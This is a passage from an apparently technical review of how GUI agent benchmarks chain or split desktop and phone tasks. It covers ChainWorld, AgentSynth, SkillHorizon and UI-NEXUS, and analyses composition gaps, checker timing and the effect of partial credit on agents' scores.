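- **Checkers that no longer apply.** Suppose the agent has to sort a spreadsheet and then add a row of totals to it. If the checker for the sorting compares the whole file with a stored answer, it will reject the file once the totals are there.

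An outdated checker is especially hard to notice, because the agent can do both tasks correctly and still fail.

### A graph of tasks that can follow each other

To avoid these problems, Siu and colleagues first built a profile of each task. A program extracted the task's app, its snapshot, the files it writes, anything it deletes and what its checker reads. Claude Opus 4.7 then added information that isn't explicit in the configuration file, such as which accounts must be signed in. The researchers excluded eight tasks that use Google Drive, leaving 361.

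The profiles are used to build a directed graph of tasks. An arrow from A to B means that after A is done, an agent can still do B and a checker can still assess B. If A exports a report as a PDF and B deletes the original report, the arrow runs only from A to B, because A can't be done after B.

In ChainWorld, an arrow from task A to task B means only that A doesn't spoil B, so two unrelated tasks can have an arrow between them. In CRAB and JarvisGUI, such an arrow means that B can use something A produced.

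The software rules out a pair of tasks if they start from different snapshots, if the first closes a program that the second needs and nothing reopens it, or if a task that runs only in the terminal would be in an unsuitable position. It scores every other pair. The score falls if the first task is likely to interfere with the second, for example by overwriting a file or changing browser data. It rises if both tasks use the same app, or if the first produces a file that the second uses.

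The snapshot rule strongly affects which tasks end up in chains, because many OSWorld snapshots belong to a single app. The Chrome snapshot has 72 tasks but produced only 27 chains, while a more general snapshot of the operating system has 31 tasks and produced 67. The snapshot for the media player VLC has only four tasks but produced 18 chains.

### From the graph to 347 chains

The software assembles chains with a beam search. It extends partial chains by one compatible task at a time and keeps only the highest-ranked ones for the next round, which avoids trying every combination. The ranking uses each chain's accumulated compatibility scores, plus a small bonus for apps that would otherwise be rare. Siu and colleagues set targets for nine kinds of chain, from two tasks in one app to four tasks across three apps.

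The search produced 5,296 candidates, too many to send to an AI judge. The software therefore chose candidates that filled gaps in the collection, had high compatibility scores and used apps whose chains the judge had tended to accept. The judge, again Claude Opus 4.7, read the instructions in each chain and decided whether one person could plausibly want all of them done.

The judge rejected only 9 of 389 chains. Siu and colleagues infer that the earlier steps had already removed most of the poor combinations. But the judge was also lenient. It was told that people multitask freely and that only a contradiction with a single consistent user should count against a chain. It also rated how natural each chain seemed, but these ratings were not used to reject any. The accepted chains averaged about 3.4 out of 5, compared with 4.51 for a separate set of 370 long instructions written by people.

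The last step checked each chain as a whole, because a chain can fail even if every neighbouring pair is compatible. Suppose task A deletes a file, task B doesn't use it and task C needs it. A can precede B and B can precede C, but C fails if all three run in that order. When a chain failed, the software removed the last task and tried again. Of the final 347 chains, 148 are shortened versions of longer ones, so the checks on pairs had missed a considerable number of conflicts.

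The result is 119 chains of two tasks, 94 of three and 134 of four. They use 189 of the 361 available tasks, so each of those appears in 5.6 chains on average. If an agent can't do one particular task, it may fail several chains for the same reason.

### Mostly independent tasks on a shared desktop

Most of these chains appear to be tasks simply joined end to end. Each instruction was written to stand on its own, and the set-up supplies the files it needs. Siu and colleagues also kept the original checkers, which weren't designed to account for earlier tasks. If a checker tests for the same spreadsheet whatever the agent did before, the agent doesn't need a result from the previous task to fill it in.

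There may be exceptions, since pairs score higher when one task produces a file that the next one uses. Siu and colleagues don't report how many chains contain such a link. They describe the chains as having "stronger cross task state dependencies" than the single tasks, which is true in the sense that a mistake in one task can affect another on the same desktop. But the second task doesn't necessarily need the first one's result.

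Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism in *OSWorld-Pro*, calling ChainWorld's tasks "loosely-connected" and saying that chaining them doesn't reflect how the parts of real work depend on each other. Their benchmark has 305 desktop tasks with an average of 9.2 subgoals, and they removed tasks whose subgoals didn't have to be done in order.

But enforcing an order doesn't necessarily make a task very hard. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro and 83.4% on OSWorld. The comparison is rough, because OSWorld-Pro has an AI judge assess the steps of a run, while OSWorld uses programs to check the final result.

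As with other simple concatenations, the criticism affects ChainWorld as a sample of office work more than as a diagnostic test.

### The same chains in one prompt or turn by turn

Siu and colleagues tested four models on every chain in two modes, which they call single turn and multi turn. In single turn, the agent received all the instructions at once. In multi turn, it received the next instruction only after finishing the previous task.

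In the one-prompt mode, the software ran every task's set-up actions at the start and put the instructions one after another. It added file locations so the agent could tell which file belonged to which task. Siu and colleagues didn't have a language model merge the instructions into smoother prose, because a paraphrase could have made those references unclear. In the turn-by-turn mode, the software applied each new task's set-up to the desktop as the agent had left it.

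Both modes allowed 75 steps per task, and each model attempted each chain once in each mode. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals, in percentage points.

| Model | Whole chains, one prompt | Whole chains, turn by turn | Subtasks, one prompt | Subtasks, turn by turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15% ± 4 | 31% ± 5 | 49% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11% ± 3 | 17% ± 4 | 32% | 50% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 5% ± 2 | 10% ± 3 | 23% | 41% |
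| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% ± 2 | 2% ± 2 | 18% | 23% |

GPT-5.5 completed about twice as many chains turn by turn as in one prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi 2.5 also completed more chains turn by turn. For each of these three models, Siu and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare the number of chains completed only turn by turn with the number completed only in one prompt. The differences were larger than chance would likely produce (p < 0.004). Gemini 3.1 Pro completed more subtasks turn by turn but no more whole chains.

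The intervals are probably somewhat too narrow. Siu and colleagues calculated them by repeatedly resampling the chains, which shows how much the results depend on the selection of chains but not how much they would vary if the same agent tried again. Resampling whole chains also ignores that many of them share tasks. Kimi 2.5 was also at a disadvantage because technical limits allowed it to see only one screenshot at a time.

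Longer chains were not always harder. In the one-prompt mode, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 17% on chains of two tasks to 5% on chains of four, and Kimi 2.5 fell from 13% to zero. But GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the chains of two, 4% of the chains of three and 13% of the chains of four. The longer chains are not just the shorter ones with a task added, so they may contain easier tasks. Siu and colleagues reasonably don't treat length alone as a measure of difficulty.

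Newer agents would probably complete more chains. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the best agents had scored above 85% on the single tasks of OSWorld-Verified.

### Different scoring in the two modes

The gain from working turn by turn is hard to interpret because the two modes also differ in when the checkers run. In the one-prompt mode, every checker runs after the agent has finished the whole chain, but in the turn-by-turn mode, each checker runs right after its own task, so later events don't change the score.

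An agent might format a spreadsheet correctly in the first task and accidentally overwrite it in the second. The chain then fails in the one-prompt mode but can still pass in the turn-by-turn mode, even though the spreadsheet is ruined.

Checking at the end can also penalise an agent that made no mistake. If validation missed a conflict between the second task and the first task's checker, doing the second task correctly will make the first appear wrong. Running the first checker before the second task begins prevents this.

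However, an agent that notices an earlier error in the one-prompt mode can repair it before the final check, whereas in the turn-by-turn mode the repair comes too late.

Some of GPT-5.5's rise from 15% to 31% may therefore come from the timing of the checks. Running all the checkers again at the end of each turn-by-turn run would show how much, and would take little extra work. It would also show how often agents damage work they have finished, which can't be determined from the published scores.

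### Flexible and capped step budgets

Both modes allow the same total number of steps, but only the one-prompt mode lets the agent choose how to divide them between tasks. For a chain of two tasks, the agent can divide 150 steps freely in the one-prompt mode, but can use at most 75 on each task in the turn-by-turn mode. If the first task takes 90 steps and the second takes 20, the agent can finish the chain only in the one-prompt mode.

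However, a per-task cap also leaves steps for later tasks. When tasks are given turn by turn, an agent that gets stuck on the first still has 75 steps for the next. The chain has already failed by then, but completing later tasks can still raise subtask success. The difference in budgets could therefore help either mode, and it affects chain success and subtask success differently.

### The missing score on single tasks

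Siu and colleagues didn't test the agents on the same tasks separately, so their results don't show how much chaining itself lowers success. They include a published OSWorld score for GPT-5.5 for context but say it doesn't cover a matching set of tasks.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports OSWorld-Verified scores of 78.7% for GPT-5.5 and 78.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. Both models had much lower subtask success in ChainWorld, where GPT-5.5 reached 63% turn by turn and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 50%. The difference may not be due to chaining, because ChainWorld uses only about half of OSWorld's tasks and repeats many of them, and the step limits and the software around the model may also differ.

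The existing runs can partly substitute for running each task separately. In the turn-by-turn mode, the first task in each chain starts from a fresh snapshot with only its own set-up, and its checker runs as soon as the task ends, so the conditions are almost the same as in a separate run. Comparing an agent's success on the same task when it comes first and when it comes later would give a much fairer estimate of the effect of chaining, but Siu and colleagues don't report success by position.

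Checker errors also accumulate when tasks are chained. Dong and colleagues audited 57 failed runs from OSWorld-Verified and found that in eight of them (14.0%), the checker had rejected a valid solution. Because the audit covered only failed runs, this figure doesn't directly measure how often checkers reject correct work. If each checker independently rejected 4% of correct results, for example, about 15% of perfectly executed four-task chains would be marked as failures.

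### Near misses and abandoned turns

Siu and colleagues also examined why chains failed. They sampled 320 failed runs, 40 for each combination of model and mode, and had GPT-5.4 mini assign each one a main cause based on summaries and excerpts of the run. The larger GPT-5.4 reviewed 96 ambiguous cases under stricter instructions.

| Main cause of failure | One prompt | Turn by turn |
|---|---|---|
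| Near miss: relevant output with a wrong value or format | 72% | 47% |
| Fragmented progress: several tasks started, none finished | 7% | 22% |
| Later-turn disengagement: at most one action in later turns before declaring the task done | 1% | 15% |
| Early fixation: too much work on the first task | 8% | 12% |
| Drift into writing scripts or debugging | 6% | 1% |
| Technical or set-up failure | 4% | 2% |
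| Other | 2% | 0% |

Near misses were the most common cause of failure in both modes. The agent usually produced a relevant file but got a detail wrong, such as a value or the formatting. Furuta and colleagues found that early web agents, by contrast, often skipped steps.

These percentages are shares of failures, and agents failed less often when given chains turn by turn. GPT-5.5 failed 85% of chains given in one prompt, and 88% of its sampled failures were near misses, so near misses account for roughly 75% of all its runs in that mode. The same calculation gives about 50% for turn-by-turn runs. This drop is larger than the fall in GPT-5.5's overall failure rate because other kinds of failure, especially fragmented progress, became more common. These estimates are rough because they rely on only 40 sampled runs per mode.

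Later-turn disengagement rose from 1% of failures in the one-prompt mode to 15% in the turn-by-turn mode, but these figures are hard to compare because the one-prompt mode has no later turns. An agent that ignored the last two instructions in a long prompt would probably get a different label. The 15% is also an average across models that differed widely, from 30% of turn-by-turn failures for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 22% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 5% for Kimi 2.5 and 2% for GPT-5.5.

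Still, the behaviour is notable in the models that showed it, because an agent that has just received a new instruction and has 75 steps left can hardly have run out of budget or overlooked the task in a long prompt. It may have mistaken the end of the previous task for the end of the session, though the coded labels can't confirm this.

Technical and set-up failures accounted for only 3% of the sample, which Siu and colleagues take as evidence that their method produces workable chains. The low rate shows that the runs seldom crashed, but it doesn't rule out conflicts between tasks. If one task makes another's checker invalid, the run continues normally and produces a file that the checker rejects, which could easily look like a near miss. Some of the many near misses in the one-prompt mode may come from such conflicts, since that mode runs every checker at the end. Siu and colleagues don't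 report having a person or a script complete each chain and pass all its checks, which would be a more convincing test.

### AgentSynth: writing the next subtask from the last

ChainWorld can only recombine tasks that people have already written. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSynth*, instead have language models write new subtasks on the OSWorld desktop. The process works as follows:

1. A model takes on a persona, such as a college student, and proposes a task that needs only a few actions.
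2. An agent tries to do it in at most ten steps.
3. Another model judges from screenshots whether the agent succeeded. If it did only part of the task, a further model rewrites the instruction to match what it achieved.
4. A model looks at the desktop and the earlier subtasks and proposes a follow-up, and the process repeats.
5. When there are enough subtasks, a model merges them into one instruction.

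Each new subtask starts from the desktop as the earlier ones left it, so there are no separate set-ups to reconcile. An agent has carried out every subtask, which is evidence that the whole task can be done. The task is harder for the agent being tested because it receives only the merged instruction and has to work out the steps itself.

In one example, the agent has to find the date of a college's 2024 graduation ceremony online, create a calendar event called "Graduation Day" with a note, and set a reminder. This is a context transition because the agent needs the date from the website to put the event on the right day.

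The model is prompted to make each follow-up task depend on the previous ones, but it doesn't always do so. In another example, the agent reads an article about investing in fossil fuels and later enters "Fossil Fuels" and "Renewables" in a spreadsheet with the values 200 and 20. The two subtasks share a topic, but the instruction includes both values, so the agent can fill in the spreadsheet without reading the article.

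AgentSynth makes tasks longer by merging more subtasks. GPT-5.1, running in an agent program called Agent S3, completed 62% of the tasks made from one subtask, 20% of those made from three and 14% of those made from six. But from one subtask to six, the average task also grew from 5 to 45 steps and from 1.2 to 3.3 apps, so the decline can't be attributed to dependencies, even though AgentSynth has more of them than ChainWorld.

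People completed 70% of a sample of 20 tasks, each made from six subtasks. The other 30% could reflect human error, unclear instructions or mistakes by the AI judge that decides whether a task succeeded. The judge agreed with people on 88% of a sample of 100 runs. When Xie and colleagues gave it results with a small error, such as a slightly wrong file name, it accepted 12% of them. Many ChainWorld runs failed because of similar errors, so a judge like this could make agents look better than a strict program would.

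### SkillHorizon: building in the dependencies

*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, October 2026) generates the dependencies together with the tasks, the opposite of ChainWorld's approach. Its agents work through software commands rather than a GUI, but the method could be applied to desktop apps whose data researchers control.

SkillHorizon simulates seven business settings, including finance, logistics and manufacturing. Its basic unit is a business activity, m = (I, O, g), where I is the input the activity needs, O is what it produces or changes, and g is the set of conditions for completing it. A generator links activities in a directed acyclic graph. Each arrow specifies which output the later activity needs and the conditions that output must meet, such as having the right quantity or still being valid.

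In the finance setting, for example, an agent converts records from different sources into a common format and then adds them up. It can close a stage of the accounts only if the totals are current and the previous stage is closed. If a source is corrected afterwards, the agent has to redo the totals. Activities also compete for shared resources, such as repair crews and spare parts, so a choice in one can limit the options in another.

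This goes further than a typical context transition, because a result that was correct when the agent produced it can later become wrong. An agent that only keeps a list of finished subtasks would miss the change.

Before including a task, Liu and colleagues had a rule-based program complete it through the same commands the agents use. Every task therefore has at least one known solution that passes the checks, whereas a ChainWorld chain that no agent completed could be difficult or broken.

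Five models were tested on 1,050 tasks of five sizes. On average, the models met 90.4% of the individual goals in the smallest tasks and 46.8% of those in the largest. Grok 4.6 did best, completing 90.0% of the smallest tasks and 52.4% of the largest.

Agents sometimes met most of the individual goals without completing the whole task. In the largest finance tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol met 85.8% of the goals but completed none of the 30 tasks. Those tasks also required the agent to review and publish the accounts as a whole, so a few missing or incorrect parts were enough to make the agent fail.

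Agents also tended to stop early, even though they received the whole task at the start. Among failed runs in which the agent submitted a final answer, 54.0% of those on the largest tasks had met less than a quarter of the goals with more than half of the allowed commands left, compared with 2.4% on the smallest tasks. Receiving instructions in separate turns therefore may not be the only cause of disengagement in ChainWorld.

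The larger tasks contain both more activities and more links between them, so the results don't show which causes the decline. The generator can set the amount of work and the pattern of dependencies separately, so researchers could keep the number of activities constant and vary only the links. ChainWorld's fixed instructions and checkers don't easily allow this.

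## The same subtasks given whole and given one at a time

Researchers can measure how much combining subtasks hurts an agent's performance by giving it the same work twice, once as a single instruction and once as separate subtasks. The difference between the two success rates is the composition gap. Siu and colleagues made such a comparison on desktops with their turn-by-turn mode. Guo and colleagues had already made one on phones in June 2025, and they also supplied any information a later subtask needed.

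The tested agents, built on GPT-4o or on models of about 7 billion parameters, are now outdated, and their scores are a poor guide to what phone agents can do in late 2026. The method is still useful, and there seems to be no newer phone experiment that compares whole and split tasks by task structure.

### Splitting 35 phone tasks by hand

Guo and colleagues split each independent sequence and context transition from UI-NEXUS-ANCHOR, the 50 tasks on controllable apps, into atomic subtasks by hand. For example, "Read the meeting time in Anna's message and set an alarm for it" might become "Open Anna's message" and then "Set an alarm for 3:00 in the Clock app". The agent can now set the right alarm even if it misread the message or forgot the time.

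| Agent | Independent sequences: whole | Independent sequences: split | Context transitions: whole | Context transitions: split | Both: whole | Both: split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3A | 55% | 70% | 60% | 93% | 57% | 80% |
| Mobile-Agent-v2 | 40% | 45% | 27% | 47% | 34% | 46% |
| Mobile-Agent-E | 35% | 45% | 27% | 47% | 31% | 46% |
| OS-Atlas-7B-Pro | 5% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 3% | 6% |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 10% | 45% | 13% | 80% | 11% | 60% |

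M3A has a composition gap of 23 percentage points, and UI-TARS has one of 49. There are 20 independent sequences and 15 context transitions, so one task changes the score by 5 points in the first group and by almost 7 in the second. The scores for split tasks are also consistent with totals of 20 and 15, which suggests that a split task counted as a success only if the agent completed every subtask. If so, the comparison is fair in one important respect, because averaging over individual subtasks would have raised the split scores even without a composition gap.

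Guo and colleagues don't report which tasks each agent gained or lost, so the totals only partly show whether chance could explain the gaps. UI-TARS went from 4 completed tasks to 21, a gain very unlikely to arise by chance even if splitting made it fail all four tasks it had completed whole (exact McNemar test, p < 0.001). M3A went from 20 to 28, which is significant at the 5% level if it lost no more than two of its original 20. Mobile-Agent-v2 completed four more tasks and Mobile-Agent-E five more, too few to rule out chance even if neither lost any.

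The published table also lists relative increases next to the overall scores, and two of them are wrong. M3A's rise from 57% to 80% is an increase of 40%, not 87%, and UI-TARS's rise from 4 tasks to 21 is an increase of 425%, not 452%.

### Larger gaps when one subtask needs another's result

Giving the subtasks one at a time helped all five agents more on context transitions than on independent sequences. M3A gained 33 points on context transitions and 15 on independent sequences, and UI-TARS gained 67 and 35.

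The whole-task scores alone would not have shown this. M3A completed 55% of the independent sequences and 60% of the context transitions, which could suggest that dependencies did it no harm. But when the subtasks were given one at a time, all five agents did better on those from the context transitions, though Mobile-Agent-v2 and Mobile-Agent-E only barely. M3A apparently lost the benefit of these easier subtasks when it had to do them together.

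Part of this difference comes from the way the tasks were split. In the alarm example, the split version tells the agent the time, so it no longer has to find the time, read it correctly or remember it. Splitting an independent sequence gives no such help, because no subtask needs an earlier result. The larger gap on context transitions is therefore consistent with dependencies making tasks harder, but it includes mistakes in reading a value as well as in remembering it. The two groups also contain different tasks, and with only 15 context transitions, a few unusual ones could have produced the same pattern in every agent.

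An agent can have a small gap because it does poorly on both versions. OS-Atlas completed one of the 35 tasks when they were given whole and two when they were split. According to Guo and colleagues, it tended to keep going after finishing a subtask, which hurt it in both versions. An agent that can't do the separate subtasks can hardly score lower when they are combined, so the gap is informative only alongside the two scores.

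### Splitting a deep dive without giving away the answer

The experiment leaves out deep dives, probably because splitting one by hand can give away the reasoning, though a less complete split would avoid that. One deep dive on Guo and colleagues' project page uses three notes in the app Markor, each listing items and quantities. The agent has to add up each item's quantity across the notes, then write a new note with the items sorted by total.

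A researcher could give the agent the contents of the three notes and leave it to do the calculation. The agent would then not have to open the notes or remember what they contain. Comparing the results with those from the whole task would show how much of the difficulty lies in collecting the information. Any remaining failures would come mostly from the calculation or from writing the new note.

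### Results on the full benchmark

In the main experiment, agents received only whole instructions. Guo and colleagues also tested the AGENT-NEXUS scheduler in this experiment, using either M3A or UI-TARS to operate the phone.

| Agent | 50 tasks on controllable apps | English online apps | Chinese online apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3A | 50% | 32% | 4% |
| Mobile-Agent-v2 | 30% | 12% | 12% |
| Mobile-Agent-E | 26% | 28% | 24% |
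| OS-Atlas-7B-Pro | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| AGENT-NEXUS with M3A | 74% | not tested | not tested |
| AGENT-NEXUS with UI-TARS | 46% | 28% | 32% |

The results for online apps are consistent with 25 tasks in each language, so each task would account for four percentage points. M3A's score drops sharply on the Chinese apps mainly because it relies on the accessibility tree, which several of those apps don't provide in usable form, rather than because the tasks combine several subtasks. In 40% of its runs on those apps, M3A produced malformed output that ended the run.

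### How AGENT-NEXUS splits a task

In AGENT-NEXUS, a GPT-4o scheduler plans the work and assigns three types of subtask to other components. "Act" subtasks go to the phone agent, "think" subtasks go to a second GPT-4o component for reasoning, and "tool" subtasks run a fixed operation. The only tool in the tested version returns the phone to its home screen.

With Anna's message, a run could go like this:

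1. The scheduler tells the phone agent to open Anna's latest message. The agent has a limited number of steps for this.
2. It then asks the reasoning component for the meeting time, which returns 3:00.
3. The tool returns the phone to the home screen.
4. The scheduler tells the phone agent to set an alarm for 3:00 in the Clock app.

The phone agent gets only the short instruction for its current subtask. The system stores each instruction and its result in a record called process memory, which is how the time gets from the message to the alarm. For an "act" subtask, the record includes the agent's reasoning and actions at each step.

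The scheduler also makes a new plan after every subtask:

πₜ₊₁ = M(sₜ₊₁, g, Pₜ₊₁)

Here M is the scheduler, s is the current state of the phone, g is the user's goal, P is the process memory and π is the list of remaining subtasks. The scheduler can't write "set an alarm for 3:00" until the message is open, because the time is in the message. If the message said that Anna had cancelled the meeting, the scheduler could drop the alarm, whereas a plan fixed in advance would still include it.

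### How much of the improvement comes from splitting?

On the controllable apps, AGENT-NEXUS raised M3A from 50% to 74% and UI-TARS from 6% to 46%. The paper's abstract gives these gains as "24% to 40%", but they are percentage points.

M3A's premature stops fell from 34% of runs to 16%. UI-TARS ran out of steps in 44% of runs, down from 84%, though running out of steps still accounted for most of its remaining failures.

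The UI-TARS result combines two changes, because the scheduler both splits the task and uses GPT-4o, a much stronger general-purpose model, for planning and reasoning. A small agent might improve with that help even if it still received the whole instruction. M3A already ran on GPT-4o, so its 24-point gain is better evidence for splitting. But the home-screen tool may have helped too, particularly since Guo and colleagues had removed M3A's own action for opening apps by name. They don't report any tests with individual components removed.

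In a more recent desktop test, *Beyond Sequential Interaction* gave OSWorld tasks to a planner that passed one-line instructions to a single worker with no memory of earlier rounds. This system completed 59.1% of the 369 tasks, compared with 51.5% for the worker's model, Seed-1.8, on its own. Here too, the extra 7.6 points may not all come from splitting the tasks, because the planner was by default another model, GPT-5.4.

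### Performance gap recovered

Guo and colleagues summarise the scheduler's benefit with a measure called performance gap recovered. It is the share of the composition gap that automatic splitting closes:

recovered = (C − W) / (S − W)

W is the agent's score on whole instructions, S is its score on the subtasks split by hand, and C is its score with the scheduler. A result of 0% means the scheduler made no difference, and 100% means it did as well as splitting by hand.

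M3A completed W = 20, S = 28 and C = 27 tasks out of 35. The scheduler therefore recovered (27 − 20) / (28 − 20) = 7/8 of the gap between W and S, or 87.5%, which the paper rounds to 88%.

The figures for UI-TARS are inconsistent. With AGENT-NEXUS, it reportedly completed 50% of the independent sequences (10 tasks) and 73% of the context transitions (11 tasks). That makes 21 of 35, or 60%, but the printed overall score is 49%, which is lower than the score for either structure. An overall score of 49% is 17 tasks, which matches the printed recovery of 76%, since (17 − 4) / (21 − 4) is 13/17. The scheduler recovered the whole gap if the scores for the two structures are right, but if the overall score is right, at least one of the structure scores is too high.

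Even when the numbers are correct, the measure is weak if the gap is small, because a single task can change the result a great deal. Each task is worth 12.5 points for M3A, whose gap is eight tasks, and would be worth 25 for Mobile-Agent-v2, whose gap is four.

The hand-split score isn't a true upper limit either, although Guo and colleagues call it a "strong ceiling". If the published scores by structure are correct, UI-TARS completed 10 independent sequences with the scheduler and nine when the tasks were split by hand, a recovery of 114%. A difference of one task could easily be chance, but the scheduler might also do better than a fixed split because it can reassign a failed subtask.

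### The cost per step

Guo and colleagues report model costs at April 2025 prices, and they count only the time that the models spent computing.

| Agent | Cost per step | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| M3A | $0.037 | 14.8 seconds |
| AGENT-NEXUS with M3A | $0.040 | 18.9 seconds |
| UI-TARS | $0.0025 | 4.4 seconds |
| AGENT-NEXUS with UI-TARS | $0.0063 | 6.5 seconds |

The scheduler increased M3A's cost per step by about 8% and its time per step by 28%. It made each UI-TARS step two and a half times as expensive, but those steps had cost very little to begin with. UI-TARS with the scheduler completed almost as many tasks as M3A alone (46% against 50%) at about a sixth of the cost per step.

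The cost of a whole task also depends on how many steps the agent takes, which the table omits. An agent that gives up early costs less to run, so a scheduler that keeps it working could raise the cost per task by more than the table's figures indicate.

### What splitting takes away

A composition gap shows that an agent has trouble with the combined task, but not which part of the combination causes the trouble. When researchers split the alarm task and supply the meeting time, the agent no longer has to divide up the instruction, remember the time or decide when to move from one subtask to the next. It may also benefit from a shorter history. Guo and colleagues don't specify whether each subtask had its own step limit or started from the home screen, either of which would also help the agent.

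Researchers could separate these influences by testing versions in between:

| What the agent receives | What it still has to do besides operating the apps |
|---|---|
| The whole instruction | Divide up the task, find and remember the time, move from the message to the alarm |
| The whole instruction and a list of subtasks | Find and remember the time, move from the message to the alarm |
| The whole instruction with the time filled in | Divide up the task, move from the message to the alarm |
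| One subtask at a time, without the time | Find and remember the time |
| One subtask at a time, with the time | Recognise when each subtask is finished |

No phone study seems to have tested all five versions on the same tasks, but several have tested something close to one of them.

A list of subtasks seems to help only a little. In *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a short list of subgoals for each task, and five phone agents attempted the tasks with and without it. The list raised their success rate from 37.8% to 40.9%. The effect varied by agent and kind of app, and was sometimes negative. The study's purpose was to test agents on unfamiliar apps, so it may understate how much a list would help with instructions with many parts.

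*How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Across 1,859 matched pairs of model and task, agents succeeded 639 times with detailed instructions and 655 times with concise ones. The detailed instructions kept agents closer to the intended route but did not help them complete more tasks.

Supplying the needed information appears to matter more for a capable agent. In the memory test by Wang, Xu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better when told what it would need, but only by about five tasks.

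The failed runs that He and colleagues classified suggest that moving between subtasks is a problem in itself. On the 42 composed tasks that their model rarely completed even though it could do each part, it left out a subtask or failed to reach the next one much more often than it passed on a wrong value. In another 75 of about 305 failed runs, it applied a later step to the wrong object, such as the wrong note.

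A shorter history may also help. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) describes a phone system in which one agent plans, another chooses the next action and a third carries it out. Without this division, success fell by 26.1 points on a set of tasks called Cloud-90. The division brought no significant benefit on short tasks that fit on one screen. The suggested explanation for the benefit on Cloud-90 is that each agent sees only the information relevant to its own job.

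### When splitting makes things worse

Automatic splitting can also do harm, as *OS-Marathon* (2026) found with long, repetitive desktop work. Its scheduler handed out one subtask at a time, each to a newly started agent. In one run, the agents had to fill in an expense report from a series of receipts. The first four subtasks went well, but on the fifth, an agent wrongly decided that the uploaded receipts were incorrect and removed them. The next agent found all the amounts filled in and only the upload button left to use, so it took its instruction to fill in the report as a request to upload one receipt.

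An agent with the full history might have detected that the earlier receipts were missing and restored them. AGENT-NEXUS has some protection against this because its scheduler keeps a record of every subtask, but the phone agent doesn't receive the whole task. Splitting a task by hand has the same weakness if the subtasks share a device and an early mistake goes uncorrected.

Researchers also have to score the split version in the same way as the whole one. In *Exploring LLM Agent Designs and Interaction Modalities for Scientific Visualization* (2026), desktop agents that received their work one step at a time passed about 60% to 65% of the steps, using less computing time and fewer tokens than on whole tasks. Errors accumulate over a whole task, so that pass rate can't be compared directly with the success rate for whole tasks.

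### Do newer agents still have a gap?

There appear to be no published results for newer models on UI-NEXUS, although Gong and colleagues listed it in 2026 among earlier phone benchmarks. Results on other benchmarks show how much agents have improved at whole tasks. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) reports an 85.5% success rate for its 27-billion-parameter model on MobileWorld's screen-only tasks, with a limit of 100 steps. These tasks are long and often involve several apps. *MobileWorld Update* reports 51.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and 47.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are somewhat older general-purpose models.

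These tests don't include a split version, so they don't measure the current gap, but their scores limit how large it can be. An agent that completes 85.5% of the whole tasks could gain at most 14.5 points from having them split, whereas UI-TARS gained 49 points on UI-NEXUS. The gap can be larger on harder tasks. On desktops, GPT-5.5 still completed twice as many ChainWorld chains when it received the tasks one at a time.

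The closest later test on phones is by He and colleagues (November 2026). They ran their model eight times on each single-goal task and kept the tasks it completed at least six times. They then ran it on 253 tasks composed entirely of these, and it succeeded 71.3% of the time.

That average alone is weak evidence of a composition gap. If an agent does each of three parts correctly 90% of the time, ordinary errors would reduce its success on the combination to 73%. But the failures were very uneven. The model succeeded in 83.7% of runs on 211 of the tasks and in only 9.2% on the other 42. Those 42 were chosen because they had gone badly, which exaggerates the contrast, but chance can't explain all of it, because the model failed 23 of them in all eight runs. If a task had two parts that each succeeded 75% of the time, the model would fail all eight runs in only about one of every 750 sets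 of eight.

Familiarity may explain some of the difference, because the model had trained on the single-goal tasks but not on the combinations. In further training, He and colleagues used 200 composed tasks with independent goals and, separately, a linked version in which later subtasks depended on earlier ones. Both versions narrowed the gap, but the linked one narrowed it more. Success on the 42 difficult tasks rose to 60.1% after linked training, compared with 40.8% after unlinked training. Runs in which the model acted on the wrong object fell from 75 to 30 after linked training and to 60 after unlinked training.

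## What whole-task and partial scores measure under each structure

Task structure and the way researchers award partial credit affect how much ordinary mistakes lower an agent's scores on longer tasks.

### Independent sequences and chains

Suppose a task has n subtasks, and the agent does each one correctly with probability p whenever it has what it needs. In an independent sequence, it always has what it needs, so its subtask success is p. It completes the whole task only if it gets all n subtasks right, which has probability pⁿ if its mistakes are unrelated to each other. This is called the product rule.

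In a strict chain, each subtask needs the correct result of the one before. Whole-task success is still pⁿ, but the agent can do the second subtask only if it got the first right, so it completes the second with probability p², the third with probability p³, and so on. Its subtask success is the average of these:

(p + p² + … + pⁿ) / n

If each of four subtasks depends on the one before it, and the agent has an 80% chance of completing each subtask it can attempt, it completes them 80%, 64%, 51% and 41% of the time, an average of 59%. If the subtasks are independent, the average is 80%. Other arrangements of the same four subtasks fall in between.

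| Structure, with four subtasks and p = 0.8 | Whole-task success | Subtask success |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sequence | 41% | 80% |
| Three separate look-ups, then a step that needs all three | 41% | 70% |
| Strict chain | 41% | 59% |

The agent is equally skilled in all three rows, but one mistake in a chain counts against every later subtask. A researcher who saw only the partial scores might wrongly conclude that dependencies strain the agent's memory. The effect of earlier mistakes could account for most of HOLO2's low subtask success (10.6%) on Chen and colleagues' dependent cross-device tasks. If p is HOLO2's 26% subtask success on the independent tasks, the formula gives about 9% for a chain of four.

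Conditional success is a better measure for chains. It is the share of runs in which the agent did a subtask correctly, counting only runs in which it had done all the earlier ones correctly. In the example this is 80% for every subtask, because a mistake isn't counted again against later subtasks. But few runs may reach the end. Out of 100 runs, only about 51 would reach the fourth subtask.

### Adding a reasoning link

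In a deep dive, the agent also has to work something out. If it does so correctly 70% of the time, whole-task success in the four-part chain falls to 0.8⁴ × 0.7, or 29%.

Very different agents could get that score:

| Success on each operation | Success on the reasoning | Whole-task success |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 100% | 29% |
| 80% | 70% | 29% |
| 90% | 44% | 29% |

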